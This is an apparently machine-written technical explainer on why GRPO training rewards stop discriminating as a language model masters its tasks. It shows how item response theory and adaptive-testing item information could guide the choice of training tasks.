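# Adaptive task selection for keeping reinforcement learning rewards informative

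## How rewards stop discriminating as a model improves

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task, the program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where the program can compare an answer with the known one or run unit tests. It has been a standard stage in building reasoning models since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

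The training signal comes from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If a model always solves a task, or never does, there are no such differences and the task provides no signal. As the model improves on a fixed set of tasks, the number it always solves grows, so the average reward rises while fewer tasks are left to learn from.

### From a checked answer to an update

The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that turns a task into a probability distribution over responses. Each attempt, or *rollout*, is a random sample from that distribution, so two attempts at the same algebra problem can differ. The checker gives each rollout a *verifiable reward*, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A task's *pass rate*, p, is the probability that the current policy solves it in one attempt. This probability can't be observed directly and must be estimated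 from rollouts. Six successes in eight rollouts suggest a value near 0.75, but the true value shifts with every update to the policy.

Training aims to raise the expected reward, but the checker is an ordinary program and offers no gradient to follow. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way around this. The gradient of the expected reward equals an average over sampled rollouts y of the reward R times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability:

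$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the task and π the policy. This is the *policy gradient*, which makes each sampled rollout more likely in proportion to its reward. It is very noisy when computed from raw rewards. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout, and a good baseline removes much of the noise. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected on that task.

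Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from the rollouts themselves. It samples a *group* of G rollouts for one task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation.

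Suppose the policy attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The update makes the six correct responses somewhat more likely and the two wrong ones much less likely.

Now suppose it succeeds all eight times. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator. These eight rollouts take about as much compute as the earlier eight but do not change the policy. Eight failures have the same effect. A group whose rewards are all equal is a *zero-variance group*, and one with at least one success and one failure is a *mixed group*. With 0/1 rewards, only mixed groups give GRPO a training signal.

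The loss curve can hide this problem. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's manual built around failed training runs, Verma (2026) points out that many runs add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This penalty can keep the loss changing even when the rewards contribute nothing.

### How often a group is mixed

If the rollouts are independent, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. A 0/1 reward leaves no other way to get zero variance, so

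$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The formula is symmetric, so a task with p = 0.05 is exactly as likely to produce a mixed group as one with p = 0.95. As the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a group of eight becomes only slightly less likely to be mixed, but between 0.8 and 0.99 that chance falls by nine-tenths.

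At p = 0.99, raising G from 8 to 64 increases the chance of a mixed group from 0.08 to 0.47 but takes eight times as many rollouts. Splitting the same 64 rollouts into groups of 8 on eight different tasks with the same p would yield 0.62 mixed groups on average, so by that count the smaller groups use rollouts more efficiently.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates recorded from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. Groups of eight would have zero variance on 44% of the problems, and groups of 64 on 17%. Drawing groups of eight from the logged attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits real rollouts well. Bay and Yearick also treat the 11.2% of problems with a recorded solve rate of exactly 0 or 1 as a floor, with zero variance at every group size. That floor is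 probably too high, because a problem with a true pass rate of 0.99 has a slightly better than even chance of being solved in all 64 attempts.

### A pool that wears out

An invented pool of 100 tasks shows what happens over a whole run with G = 8. At the start the policy has a pass rate of 0.8 on 20 tasks, 0.5 on 40, 0.1 on 30 and 0 on the last 10. Midway through training, 10 tasks stand at 0.99, 20 at 0.95, 30 at 0.8, 20 at 0.5, 10 at 0.1 and the same 10 at 0. Late in training, 62 stand at 0.99, 18 at 0.95, 5 at 0.8, 5 at 0.5, and the stubborn 10 have still not moved. The formula then gives these expected counts for one pass over the pool:

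| Stage | Mean pass rate | Mixed groups | All solved | All failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.39 | 73 | 4 | 23 |
| Middle | 0.64 | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Late | 0.85 | 20 | 70 | 10 |

Each pass uses 800 rollouts. In the late pass, 640 of them go to groups that don't change the policy, and ten tasks supply nearly half of the mixed groups.

Real runs show the same drift. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter model for competition mathematics, found that the proportion of tasks with an accuracy of 1 kept rising during training. The report plots this rise but gives no number for it in the text. As the proportion rose, fewer tasks in each batch contributed a gradient, which made the average gradient noisier. The report's remedy, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing tasks and discarding zero-variance groups until the batch is full.

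In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 12,000 problems from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems solved in every rollout rose from near zero to over 50% within the first 50 steps, then settled at around 75%. At step 250, the model still failed every rollout on about 5% of the problems. Xu and colleagues put the number of problems that remained useful at roughly 3,000; subtracting those that the model always failed leaves about 2,400. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also mentions more fully solved problems in the later stages of its mathematics training.

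The zero-variance share levelled off at 75%, although the arithmetic alone would allow it to go higher. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of GRPO on 6,000 tasks, with starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math, it rose toward one. But each simulated task had its own parameter, so the policy could master nearly all of them. Real pools seem to retain some tasks that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

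Removing easy tasks before training can still leave many tasks on which every rollout gets the same reward. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used already filtered data to train small models to call software tools, and only about 20% of the tasks gave mixed groups. Through most of training, a task that the policy had solved in every rollout of one epoch (one pass over the data) had a better than 80% chance of being solved in every rollout of the next, and better than 90% in conversations of several turns, so most of these perfect results were evidently not due to chance.

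*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether the lost signal reduces learning. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 128 times on each of 7,500 MATH problems. It solved 2,455 every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times. Ordinary training on the full set raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to only 40.9%. Training instead on 2,147 problems from a harder collection, with pass rates near one half, raised it to 44.0%. The comparison changes the content of the tasks as well as the pass rate, but it does show that the model could still improve when the MATH problems had stopped helping.

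Stronger models start closer to this point. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 82.5% on the MATH benchmark before the study's reinforcement learning began.

### Mastered, out of reach, or wrongly scored

A rising share of zero-variance groups does not by itself show that the policy has mastered its tasks, because a group has zero variance whether all its answers fail or all succeed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight and found zero variance in 53.6% of groups early on, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. This share started much higher than the one Xu and colleagues saw and rose much more gently. Some tasks may have moved from all-fail to mixed while others moved from mixed to all-correct, but we can't tell because the figures combine all-fail and all-correct groups.

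Zero-variance groups can be mostly all wrong or mostly all correct. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports one setting, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on hard problems, in which 45% of groups were all wrong and 17% all correct before any filtering. The total of 62% nearly matches Yu and colleagues' figure from late in training. Xu and colleagues' run, by contrast, ended with fifteen all-solved problems for every all-failed one. The 1.7-billion-parameter model needs easier tasks or more attempts per task, while Xu and colleagues' run needs harder tasks. Verma therefore recommends logging, from the first step, the all-right and all-wrong shares separately.

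Verma's first serious run was a pure example of the out-of-reach case. The reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the starting model could not do the task at all, so there was no success to reinforce. In a later run on hard competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter model learned steadily from the steps that contained mixed groups, even though 70% of its steps showed zero reward. Verma had already written the order to kill that run before it proved healthy.

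So a string of failures is weak evidence that a task is beyond the policy. At a pass rate of 0.01, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 1,023 MATH problems and looked at 218 that a published rule had set aside for earning no reward in training. Given 128 fresh attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once, which means small groups had missed rare successes on more than half of these apparently impossible problems.

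A broken checker can make a task look out of reach by misreading the format of correct answers and rejecting them, or make it look mastered by accepting everything. *P1-VL* (2026) also notes that a pass rate of exactly zero can mean either hard reasoning or a malformed question. Easier tasks and larger groups won't fix a faulty checker or question. Someone has to read the responses to find the fault, so Verma's checklist for a reward stuck at zero puts the code that extracts the answer among the first things to inspect.

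### Why a learned baseline does not rescue the signal

GRPO's exact zeros come from its choice of baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the only reward arrives at the end of a response and is not discounted, PPO's advantage reduces to the reward minus the critic's prediction.

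If a policy solves a task with probability p = 0.99 and the critic has learned this, the critic predicts 0.99 before the policy starts writing. A success then has an advantage of 0.01, and a failure, which happens about once in a hundred attempts, has an advantage of −0.99. The average size of the advantage is 2p(1−p), or about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a task that the policy solves half the time. Unlike GRPO, PPO can still use a failure when there is no success to compare it with, but the critic's errors easily swamp the small remaining signal. If the critic predicts 0.95 on this task, every success gets an advantage of 0.05, five times the correct amount. Pan and colleagues found that critic error can outweigh the information a critic adds, especially early in training.

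Training depends on tasks that the current policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and the set of such tasks changes as the policy learns. Test designers face a similar problem, because a question that every examinee answers correctly does not distinguish between them. Educational measurement addresses this with item response theory, which places people and questions on one scale, and item information, which measures how much a response to a question reveals about a person's ability. Adaptive tests use both to pick each question based on the answers so far. Can the same tools choose training tasks for a language model, when the model changes with every update and the goal is to improve it rather than measure it?

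## How adaptive tests measure ability and choose questions

A raw score depends on the questions as much as on the person. Someone who gets 70% on an easy test may know less than someone who gets 40% on a hard one. Item response theory separates the two influences by placing each test taker's *ability* and the *difficulty* of each question, or *item*, on the same scale. The gap between ability and difficulty determines the chance of a right answer. This makes scores from different sets of questions comparable, so an adaptive test can give each person a different set.

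### Three response curves

The simplest model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. With θ for ability and b for difficulty, the probability of a right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in units called *logits*. Someone 1.1 logits above the item succeeds 75% of the time and someone 2.2 logits above it 90%, but reaching 99% takes 4.6 logits. The curve of success probability against ability is S-shaped. It is nearly flat close to zero for people far below the item, steepest where ability equals difficulty, and nearly flat again close to one. Every item has the same curve, shifted left if the item is easy and right if it is hard, so an item that is harder than another for one person is harder for everyone.

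Real items differ in more than difficulty. On some, the chance of success jumps within a narrow band of ability, while on others it creeps up. The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* a for this:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

When an item's discrimination a is 1, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 logits of ability. When a is 2, it rises over half that distance, so the curve is steeper. The curves of two items can cross if their discriminations differ. If a steep item and a shallow one have the same difficulty, the steep one is harder for people whose ability is below that level and easier for people above it. An item with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination, because able test takers lose the point as often as weak ones.

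Multiple-choice questions need one more parameter, since a person who knows nothing still gets some of them right. De Ayala (2022), in *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*, builds the three-parameter model from two ways of succeeding. Let L be the probability of success under the two-parameter model. The test taker either succeeds in that way or, failing that, guesses correctly with probability c:

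$$p = L + c(1 - L) = c + (1 - c)L$$

The S-shaped curve now rises from a floor of c instead of zero. At θ = b, the chance of success is halfway between c and 1, which is 0.625 for a question with four equally plausible options. Difficulty therefore marks the 50% point only when c is zero.

### What one answer reveals about ability

Item information is the Fisher information that one response gives about θ, and a short derivation gives its form. Write y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is y log p + (1−y) log(1−p), and its derivative with respect to ability is

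$$\frac{y - p}{p(1-p)} \cdot \frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

Fisher information is the average square of this derivative. The average of (y−p)² is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, p(1−p), which leaves

$$I(\theta) = \frac{(dp/d\theta)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the squared slope of the response curve, and the denominator is the noise in a single response. An item is informative if a small change in ability changes the chance of success a lot relative to that noise.

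Under the Rasch model, the slope is p(1−p), and so is the information. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. The answer is also noisiest there, but the steepness of the curve more than makes up for the noise. At p = 0.9 the information is 0.09, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so 25 answers to an item that easy provide roughly as much information as one answer to a well-matched item. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same product to rank training tasks, for reasons related to the training gradient.

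Discrimination multiplies the slope by a and hence the information by a²:

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

An item with a = 2 that a test taker gets right 90% of the time has an information of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. An item with a = 1 and a 50% success rate has an information of 0.25. The first item is the better choice, but a rule based only on closeness to 50% success would select the second.

High discrimination makes an item's information curve taller but also narrower, so the steep item is better only when its difficulty is close to the test taker's ability. In this example, the test taker's ability is 1.1 logits above the item's difficulty. Someone 2.2 logits above it would succeed almost 99% of the time, and the information would drop to 0.05, while an item with a = 1 at the same distance would still give 0.09.

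Guessing lowers the whole curve and shifts its peak:

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}\left(\frac{p-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

A right answer may now be luck, and the weaker the test taker, the likelier that is. The most informative item is therefore somewhat easier than before. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, give its position:

$$b = \theta - \frac{1}{a}\log\frac{1+\sqrt{1+8c}}{2}$$

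For a = 1 and c = 0.25, the most informative item is 0.31 logits below the test taker's ability. L is then 0.577, so the success rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.577, or about 0.68. This item's information is 0.155, compared with a maximum of 0.25 without guessing. At a success rate of 0.5, the information would be only 0.11. With two answer options, c = 0.5 and information peaks at a success rate of 0.81.

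*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks with partial credit, where scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, such as a translation metric or a rating by a language model. It keeps the logistic curve for the expected score μ and gives the score a normal distribution with variance kμ(1−μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. The main term of the information is then μ(1−μ)/k, which has the same form as before, with 1/k in place of a².

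If the answers are independent once ability is given, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i(\theta)}}$$

Linacre (2000), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, gives 0.2 logits as a typical target for the standard error of an ability estimate. Reaching it takes a total information of 25, which requires 100 perfectly matched Rasch items, meaning items the test taker solves 50% of the time. It would take 278 items if the test taker solved them 90% of the time.

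### The test as a loop

An adaptive test starts from a guess at the person's ability and picks the unused item that is most informative at that level. After each response, it re-estimates ability from all the answers so far and uses the new estimate to pick the next item. It stops when the estimate is precise enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Linacre recounts that the psychologist Alfred Binet adapted his 1905 intelligence test to each child by sorting the items by difficulty, starting near a guessed level and moving up or down from there.

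The first item usually has medium difficulty because nothing is known yet about the person's ability. Linacre notes that this choice has little effect on the measurement, although a question that is much too hard may discourage the person from trying.

The following example is a short adaptive test with Rasch items. These items all have the same discrimination, so the most informative one is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. The example assumes that the bank has an item at every difficulty the test needs.

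| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | right | none yet | – |
| 2 | 1.00 | right | none yet | – |
| 3 | 2.00 | wrong | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.80 | wrong | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.22 | right | 1.67 | 0.96 |

After two right answers there is still no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because a higher ability always makes an unbroken run of right answers more likely. Chang and Ying's procedure therefore keeps raising the difficulty until the first wrong answer. Balkır and colleagues instead start with a prior distribution over ability, which keeps the estimate finite from the beginning.

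Once the test taker has made a mistake, the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. The test taker got two of the first three items right. At θ = 1.80 the chances of success on those three items are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00, so the estimate is 1.80. The fourth item then has a difficulty of 1.80, and the test taker gets it wrong. The expected number of right answers must now be 2 over four items, so the estimate falls to 1.22. A right answer to the fifth item raises it to 1.67.

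*Practical adaptive testing* (Wright, 1988) describes a version simple enough to run with pencil and paper. The ability estimate is the average difficulty of the items taken plus the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. For this run, that gives 1.20 + log(3/2) = 1.61, with a standard error of 0.91, both close to the exact values.

Whether the test can stop here depends on its purpose. The five answers have a total information of 1.09, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 would take about 96 more items, even if each item's difficulty perfectly matched the test taker's ability. A pass/fail test needs much less information. One of Linacre's stopping rules ends the test when the estimate is at least two standard errors from the pass mark. With a pass mark of −0.5, this test taker would already have passed.

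Chang and Ying proved that, for the Rasch model with an unlimited item bank, the ability estimate converges to the true ability even though the test chooses each item using an uncertain estimate. As the number of items n grows, the estimate's variance approaches 4/n, the same as if the tester had matched every item to the true ability.

Their result for the two-parameter model assumes that the discriminations stay within fixed bounds. In a counterexample, each item's discrimination grows with the cube of its position in the test. Successive answers then move the estimate less and less, so a run of early mistakes can leave it permanently too low, even if every later answer is right.

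### What working tests add to the rule

Wise and Kingsbury describe adaptive testing as simple in theory but much more complex to plan and maintain. Most of the complications restrict or replace the rule of always choosing the most informative item.

One weakness of the rule is that it computes information at a single estimate, which may be far off early in a test. In the run above, the standard error after three items was 1.31 logits, so a very steep item chosen to match the estimate could easily give little information at the test taker's actual ability. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe several replacements in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*. One uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, to compare how people at the current estimate and people at nearby abilities would answer an item. It adds up these differences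 over a range of 3/√t on either side of the estimate after t answers, which is 1.5 logits after four answers and 0.3 after a hundred. Other methods average the Fisher information over all plausible abilities, weighted by how well each fits the answers so far.

The *a-stratified* method sorts the item bank by discrimination, uses the less discriminating items while the ability estimate is rough, and saves the most discriminating ones for the end. Chang and Ying's analysis supports this order, and their simulations gave smaller errors when discrimination increased during the test than when it decreased.

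The a-stratified method also spreads use across the bank. Choosing items only for maximum information uses the same few highly informative items repeatedly and leaves many others unused. This is a security problem in examinations because heavily used items soon leak. *Exposure control* limits how often each item appears. The Sympson–Hetter method shows a selected item only with a preset probability, which is lower for items the algorithm selects often. A simpler approach picks at random among the few most informative items.

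In trials on its practice English test, Duolingo accounted for uncertainty about ability and used randomness to limit how often any item appeared. *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which draws plausible abilities from the current probability distribution, adds random noise to each item's discrimination, and chooses the item with the highest average information over the draws. The bank held 3,290 vocabulary items in which the test taker decides whether a word is real. The most-used item accounted for 0.56% to 0.74% of all presentations, compared with about 1% in the old, non-adaptive version. Use was still quite concentrated, since each item would have accounted for 0.03% if all were used equally.

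In the same trials, the old version used 72 of these items and the new adaptive version used 18. The correlation between people's scores on two sittings fell from about 0.71 to about 0.56, whereas the standard formula for cutting a test to a quarter of its length predicts a fall to 0.38. Adaptive choice probably accounts for some of the difference, but the new version also showed words one at a time instead of on cards of 18, so the trials don't isolate the effect of adaptive choice.

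*Content balancing* makes sure the test covers its subject. A mathematics test may need fixed shares of algebra and geometry, even if the most informative items at some ability level are all algebra. Linacre points out that this can force the test to use items well above or below the person's level when a topic has nothing closer. An occasional item far from that level can also reveal gaps in knowledge that a test with only matched items would miss.

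### Where the item parameters come from

Maximum-information selection requires the parameters of every item before the test begins. Testers estimate them through *calibration*, in which they give the items to many people, record who got what right, and fit the response model to all the answers. According to Sharpnack and colleagues, this takes hundreds of responses per item if the testers know nothing else about the item. For new items, Sharpnack and colleagues predicted the parameters from text features, such as word frequency and a language model's internal representations, and corrected the predictions with a limited number of responses.

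Balkır and colleagues use a shortcut to estimate item difficulty. They set the average ability of their calibration models to zero and compute each item's difficulty as log((1−m)/m), where m is the item's average score. An item with an average score of 0.8 gets a difficulty of −1.39, and one with 0.2 gets +1.39. If every model or no model solves an item, the formula gives an infinite value, so the data can't determine the item's difficulty.

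Calibration can take more computation than the adaptive test saves. Balkır and colleagues ranked unseen language models using 2% of the items in the full benchmarks, but first had to run other models on all the items. They estimate that the savings make up for calibration after about 70 model evaluations per dataset.

Setting the average ability to zero was a convention, and some such convention is necessary because the Rasch formula contains only the difference θ − b. If every ability and difficulty rises by one logit, all probabilities stay the same, so the two versions fit any data equally well. The two-parameter model also leaves the unit open, since doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because of this *indeterminacy*, a calibration fixes positions only relative to one another.

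Two calibrations can't be compared directly if their zeros differ. Suppose one group of test takers calibrates a bank in spring and a stronger group calibrates an extended bank in autumn, with each group's average ability set to zero. An unchanged item will look easier in autumn because the zero has moved. *Linking* puts both calibrations on one scale using anchor items that appear in both. If the anchors' average difficulty is 0.3 in spring and −0.5 in autumn, adding 0.8 to every autumn ability and difficulty aligns the two Rasch scales. The two-parameter model also needs a scaling factor to match the units.

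Linking relies on the anchors keeping their positions. *Item parameter drift* is a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination over time, for instance because its answer has leaked or schools have begun to teach the method it needs. A general improvement among test takers makes all items easier by the same amount and should be counted as a change in ability, whereas drift moves one item relative to the others. If one of five anchors becomes 1.5 logits easier while the rest do not change, a link based on the average is off by 0.3 logits for everyone. Sharpnack and colleagues recalibrate their bank when the test-taking population, the interface or the preparation materials change. A model in training is effectively the only test taker, and it changes at every update, which makes tracking difficulty a separate problem.

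### What has to hold for the scale to work

The models above assume that a single ability explains performance on every item. Linacre gives the example of a mathematics problem written in long, difficult prose, which violates this assumption. A wrong answer could come from weak arithmetic or weak reading, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. Multidimensional models estimate several abilities for each person, but they require more data and make item selection harder.

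They also assume *local independence*, which means that once a person's ability is known, their answer to one item doesn't help predict their answer to another. Two questions about the same passage often violate this assumption, because someone who misreads the passage will probably miss both. Adding up the questions' information as if they were independent then makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is.

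Adaptive testing also assumes that the test-taker's true ability stays constant throughout the test, as Zhuang and colleagues state, because the estimate treats early and late answers as evidence about the same θ. People can violate this assumption by tiring or by learning from earlier questions. A language model with frozen weights that sees each question separately satisfies it almost perfectly, but a model in the middle of reinforcement learning does not. The clearest evidence on how which items are informative changes with a model's ability therefore comes from testing frozen copies saved during training.

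### Informative items from the start to the end of a training run

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to models during pretraining, when they learn to predict text. They calibrated the two-parameter model on the results of 102 pretrained language models from a public leaderboard, excluding the test models and their close relatives. They then evaluated 61 to 94 checkpoints, or saved copies, from each of six training runs, using models with 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters. Six benchmarks covered science questions, school mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and everyday reasoning, for a total of 2,802 checkpoint-benchmark pairs. The answers never altered the models' weights, so the experiment cannot show that training on the selected items would have helped.

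In a simulation, ability rose steadily from −7 to +7 over 50 checkpoints. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the right continuation of a short text, the most informative items shifted from very easy ones at the start to very hard ones at the end. With a real model, OLMo1-7B, the adaptive test also selected very easy HellaSwag items for early checkpoints and harder ones as the model improved, so no fixed set of 50 items would have suited the whole run.

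Hofmann and colleagues compared three methods using the same number of items: random items scored by accuracy, random items scored by estimated ability, and adaptively chosen items scored by estimated ability. They judged each method on three criteria. *Validity* is how well a result on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another benchmark for the same skill, measured as the distance between the predicted and true ranks. *Variance* is how much the measured curve jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, relative to its overall change. *Saturation* is measured by how consistently the score moves in one direction as training continues, where 1 means it never reverses.

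| Measure | Items | Random, accuracy | Random, ability | Adaptive, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variance (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Consistency of direction (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
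| | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Scoring by ability, which takes into account which items a model got right, produces most of the gain in validity, while adaptive selection produces most of the drop in variance. At 500 items, ability scores on random items were slightly noisier than plain accuracy, while adaptive selection cut the noise by more than half. The advantage in validity nearly vanishes at 500 items, as expected when both methods use a large part of the available questions. But 50 adaptive items still beat accuracy on the complete benchmarks by all three measures.

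Adaptive testing also revealed progress that did not show up in accuracy. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising to the end. The easy items in a random sample could no longer show improvement, whereas the adaptive test had moved to items that the model could still fail.

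The number of items needed for a given precision also changed during training. Hofmann and colleagues ran a version that stopped once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, it needed about 20 items at the start and more than 80 midway through.

Selecting questions by information also avoided faulty ones. In 100-item tests on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled items on average and adaptive selection included 0.01, although the algorithm had no data on which labels were wrong. Mislabelled items usually have low discrimination (a), and because information scales with a², they provide almost none.

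When Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability across all six benchmarks, one model appeared to improve on TruthfulQA during training, although its accuracy there was falling. The shared scale hid the decline because it gave weight to the items that followed the general trend, so they fitted a separate scale to each benchmark. Using two to five abilities per benchmark instead of one did not consistently improve the results. Their statistical model also has no guessing parameter, although most of the benchmarks are multiple choice. Its information values are therefore least reliable for weak checkpoints that succeed largely by chance.

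All the items that none of the 102 calibration models solved get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model quickly reaches these items, and the test then has no basis for choosing between them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly refitting the item parameters with results from newer models.

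## How item information relates to the training gradient

Picking training tasks by item information assumes that the task that reveals most about the model's ability also improves the model most. The two are related because the formula for item information includes the slope of the expected reward, which policy-gradient training follows. How well the assumption holds depends on whether one number can describe the model's improvement and on what the developer wants training to achieve.

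### Information as a signal-to-noise ratio

The following derivation does not come from any of the works cited here. Let θ in the two-parameter model be the ability of the language model in training, which updates can raise. With a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is the chance of success p, so the slope of the response curve, a·p(1−p), is also the slope of the expected reward in ability. Item information, the squared slope divided by the variance of one answer, is therefore the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one reward:

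$$\frac{(a\,p(1-p))^2}{p(1-p)} = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

The signal is the change in expected reward per logit of ability, and the noise is the reward's standard deviation.

Suppose an update raises ability by 0.1 logits. On a task with discrimination a = 1 and success probability p = 0.5, the resulting change in average reward equals its standard error at 400 rollouts. At p = 0.95, this takes about 2,100 rollouts. Doubling the first task's discrimination reduces the number it needs from 400 to 100.

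All of this assumes a single shared direction of improvement, which a network with billions of parameters need not have. An algebra problem and a geometry problem can both have a pass rate of 0.5 and an information of 0.25 even if practice on one doesn't improve performance on the other. Discrimination applies poorly to training for a related reason. Testers estimate it from differences between test takers, as Hofmann and colleagues did with 102 separately trained models. Even if an item sharply separates those models, a given model's pass rate on it may barely change when the model trains on it.

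Still, the factor a² captures something that the pass rate misses. If a broken checker accepts half of all answers at random, the pass rate is 0.5, the reward variance is at its maximum, and nearly every group of eight is mixed. GRPO would compute large advantages and reinforce whichever responses the checker happened to accept. But no change in the policy can alter this pass rate, so the slope and the information are both zero.

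### Why the most informative pass rate depends on the scale

Information is always about some quantity, and the choice of quantity changes which tasks come out on top. One attempt has an information of 1/(p(1−p)) about the pass rate itself. That is 4 at p = 0.5, its lowest value, and about 21 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. To convert to another coordinate u, multiply by the squared rate of change:

$$I(u) = I(p)\left(\frac{dp}{du}\right)^2$$

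For the log-odds, x = log(p/(1−p)), the rate of change dp/dx is p(1−p), so the information becomes p(1−p). Now it is highest at 0.5.

The same data can rank two tasks differently by precision, depending on whether we estimate the pass rate or its log-odds. After 100 rollouts, the standard error of the pass rate is 0.05 at p = 0.5 and 0.022 at p = 0.95, so the easy task gives the more precise estimate. In log-odds, the standard errors are 0.20 and 0.46, so the task at p = 0.5 gives the more precise estimate.

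Item response theory assumes that a gain in ability shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount on all equally discriminating items. A gain of 0.1 logits then raises a pass rate of 0.5 by 0.025 but a pass rate of 0.95 by only 0.005, so progress is easiest to detect on tasks with a pass rate near 0.5. If training instead added the same amount to every pass rate, progress would be hardest to detect on those tasks. The preference for tasks with a pass rate of 0.5 therefore depends partly on an assumption about how models improve, which needs its own evidence.

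### What different training rules favour

Reinforcement learning researchers reached similar scores by starting from training. The simplest is the reward variance p(1−p), also called learnability, where p is the probability of success. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the average absolute GRPO advantage. In a large group, a success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a failure has −√(p/(1−p)), so the average absolute value is 2√(p(1−p)). Chen and colleagues treat this as a proxy for immediate learning gain because the advantage multiplies each response's gradient. A selector can also use the probability that a group contains both successes and failures.

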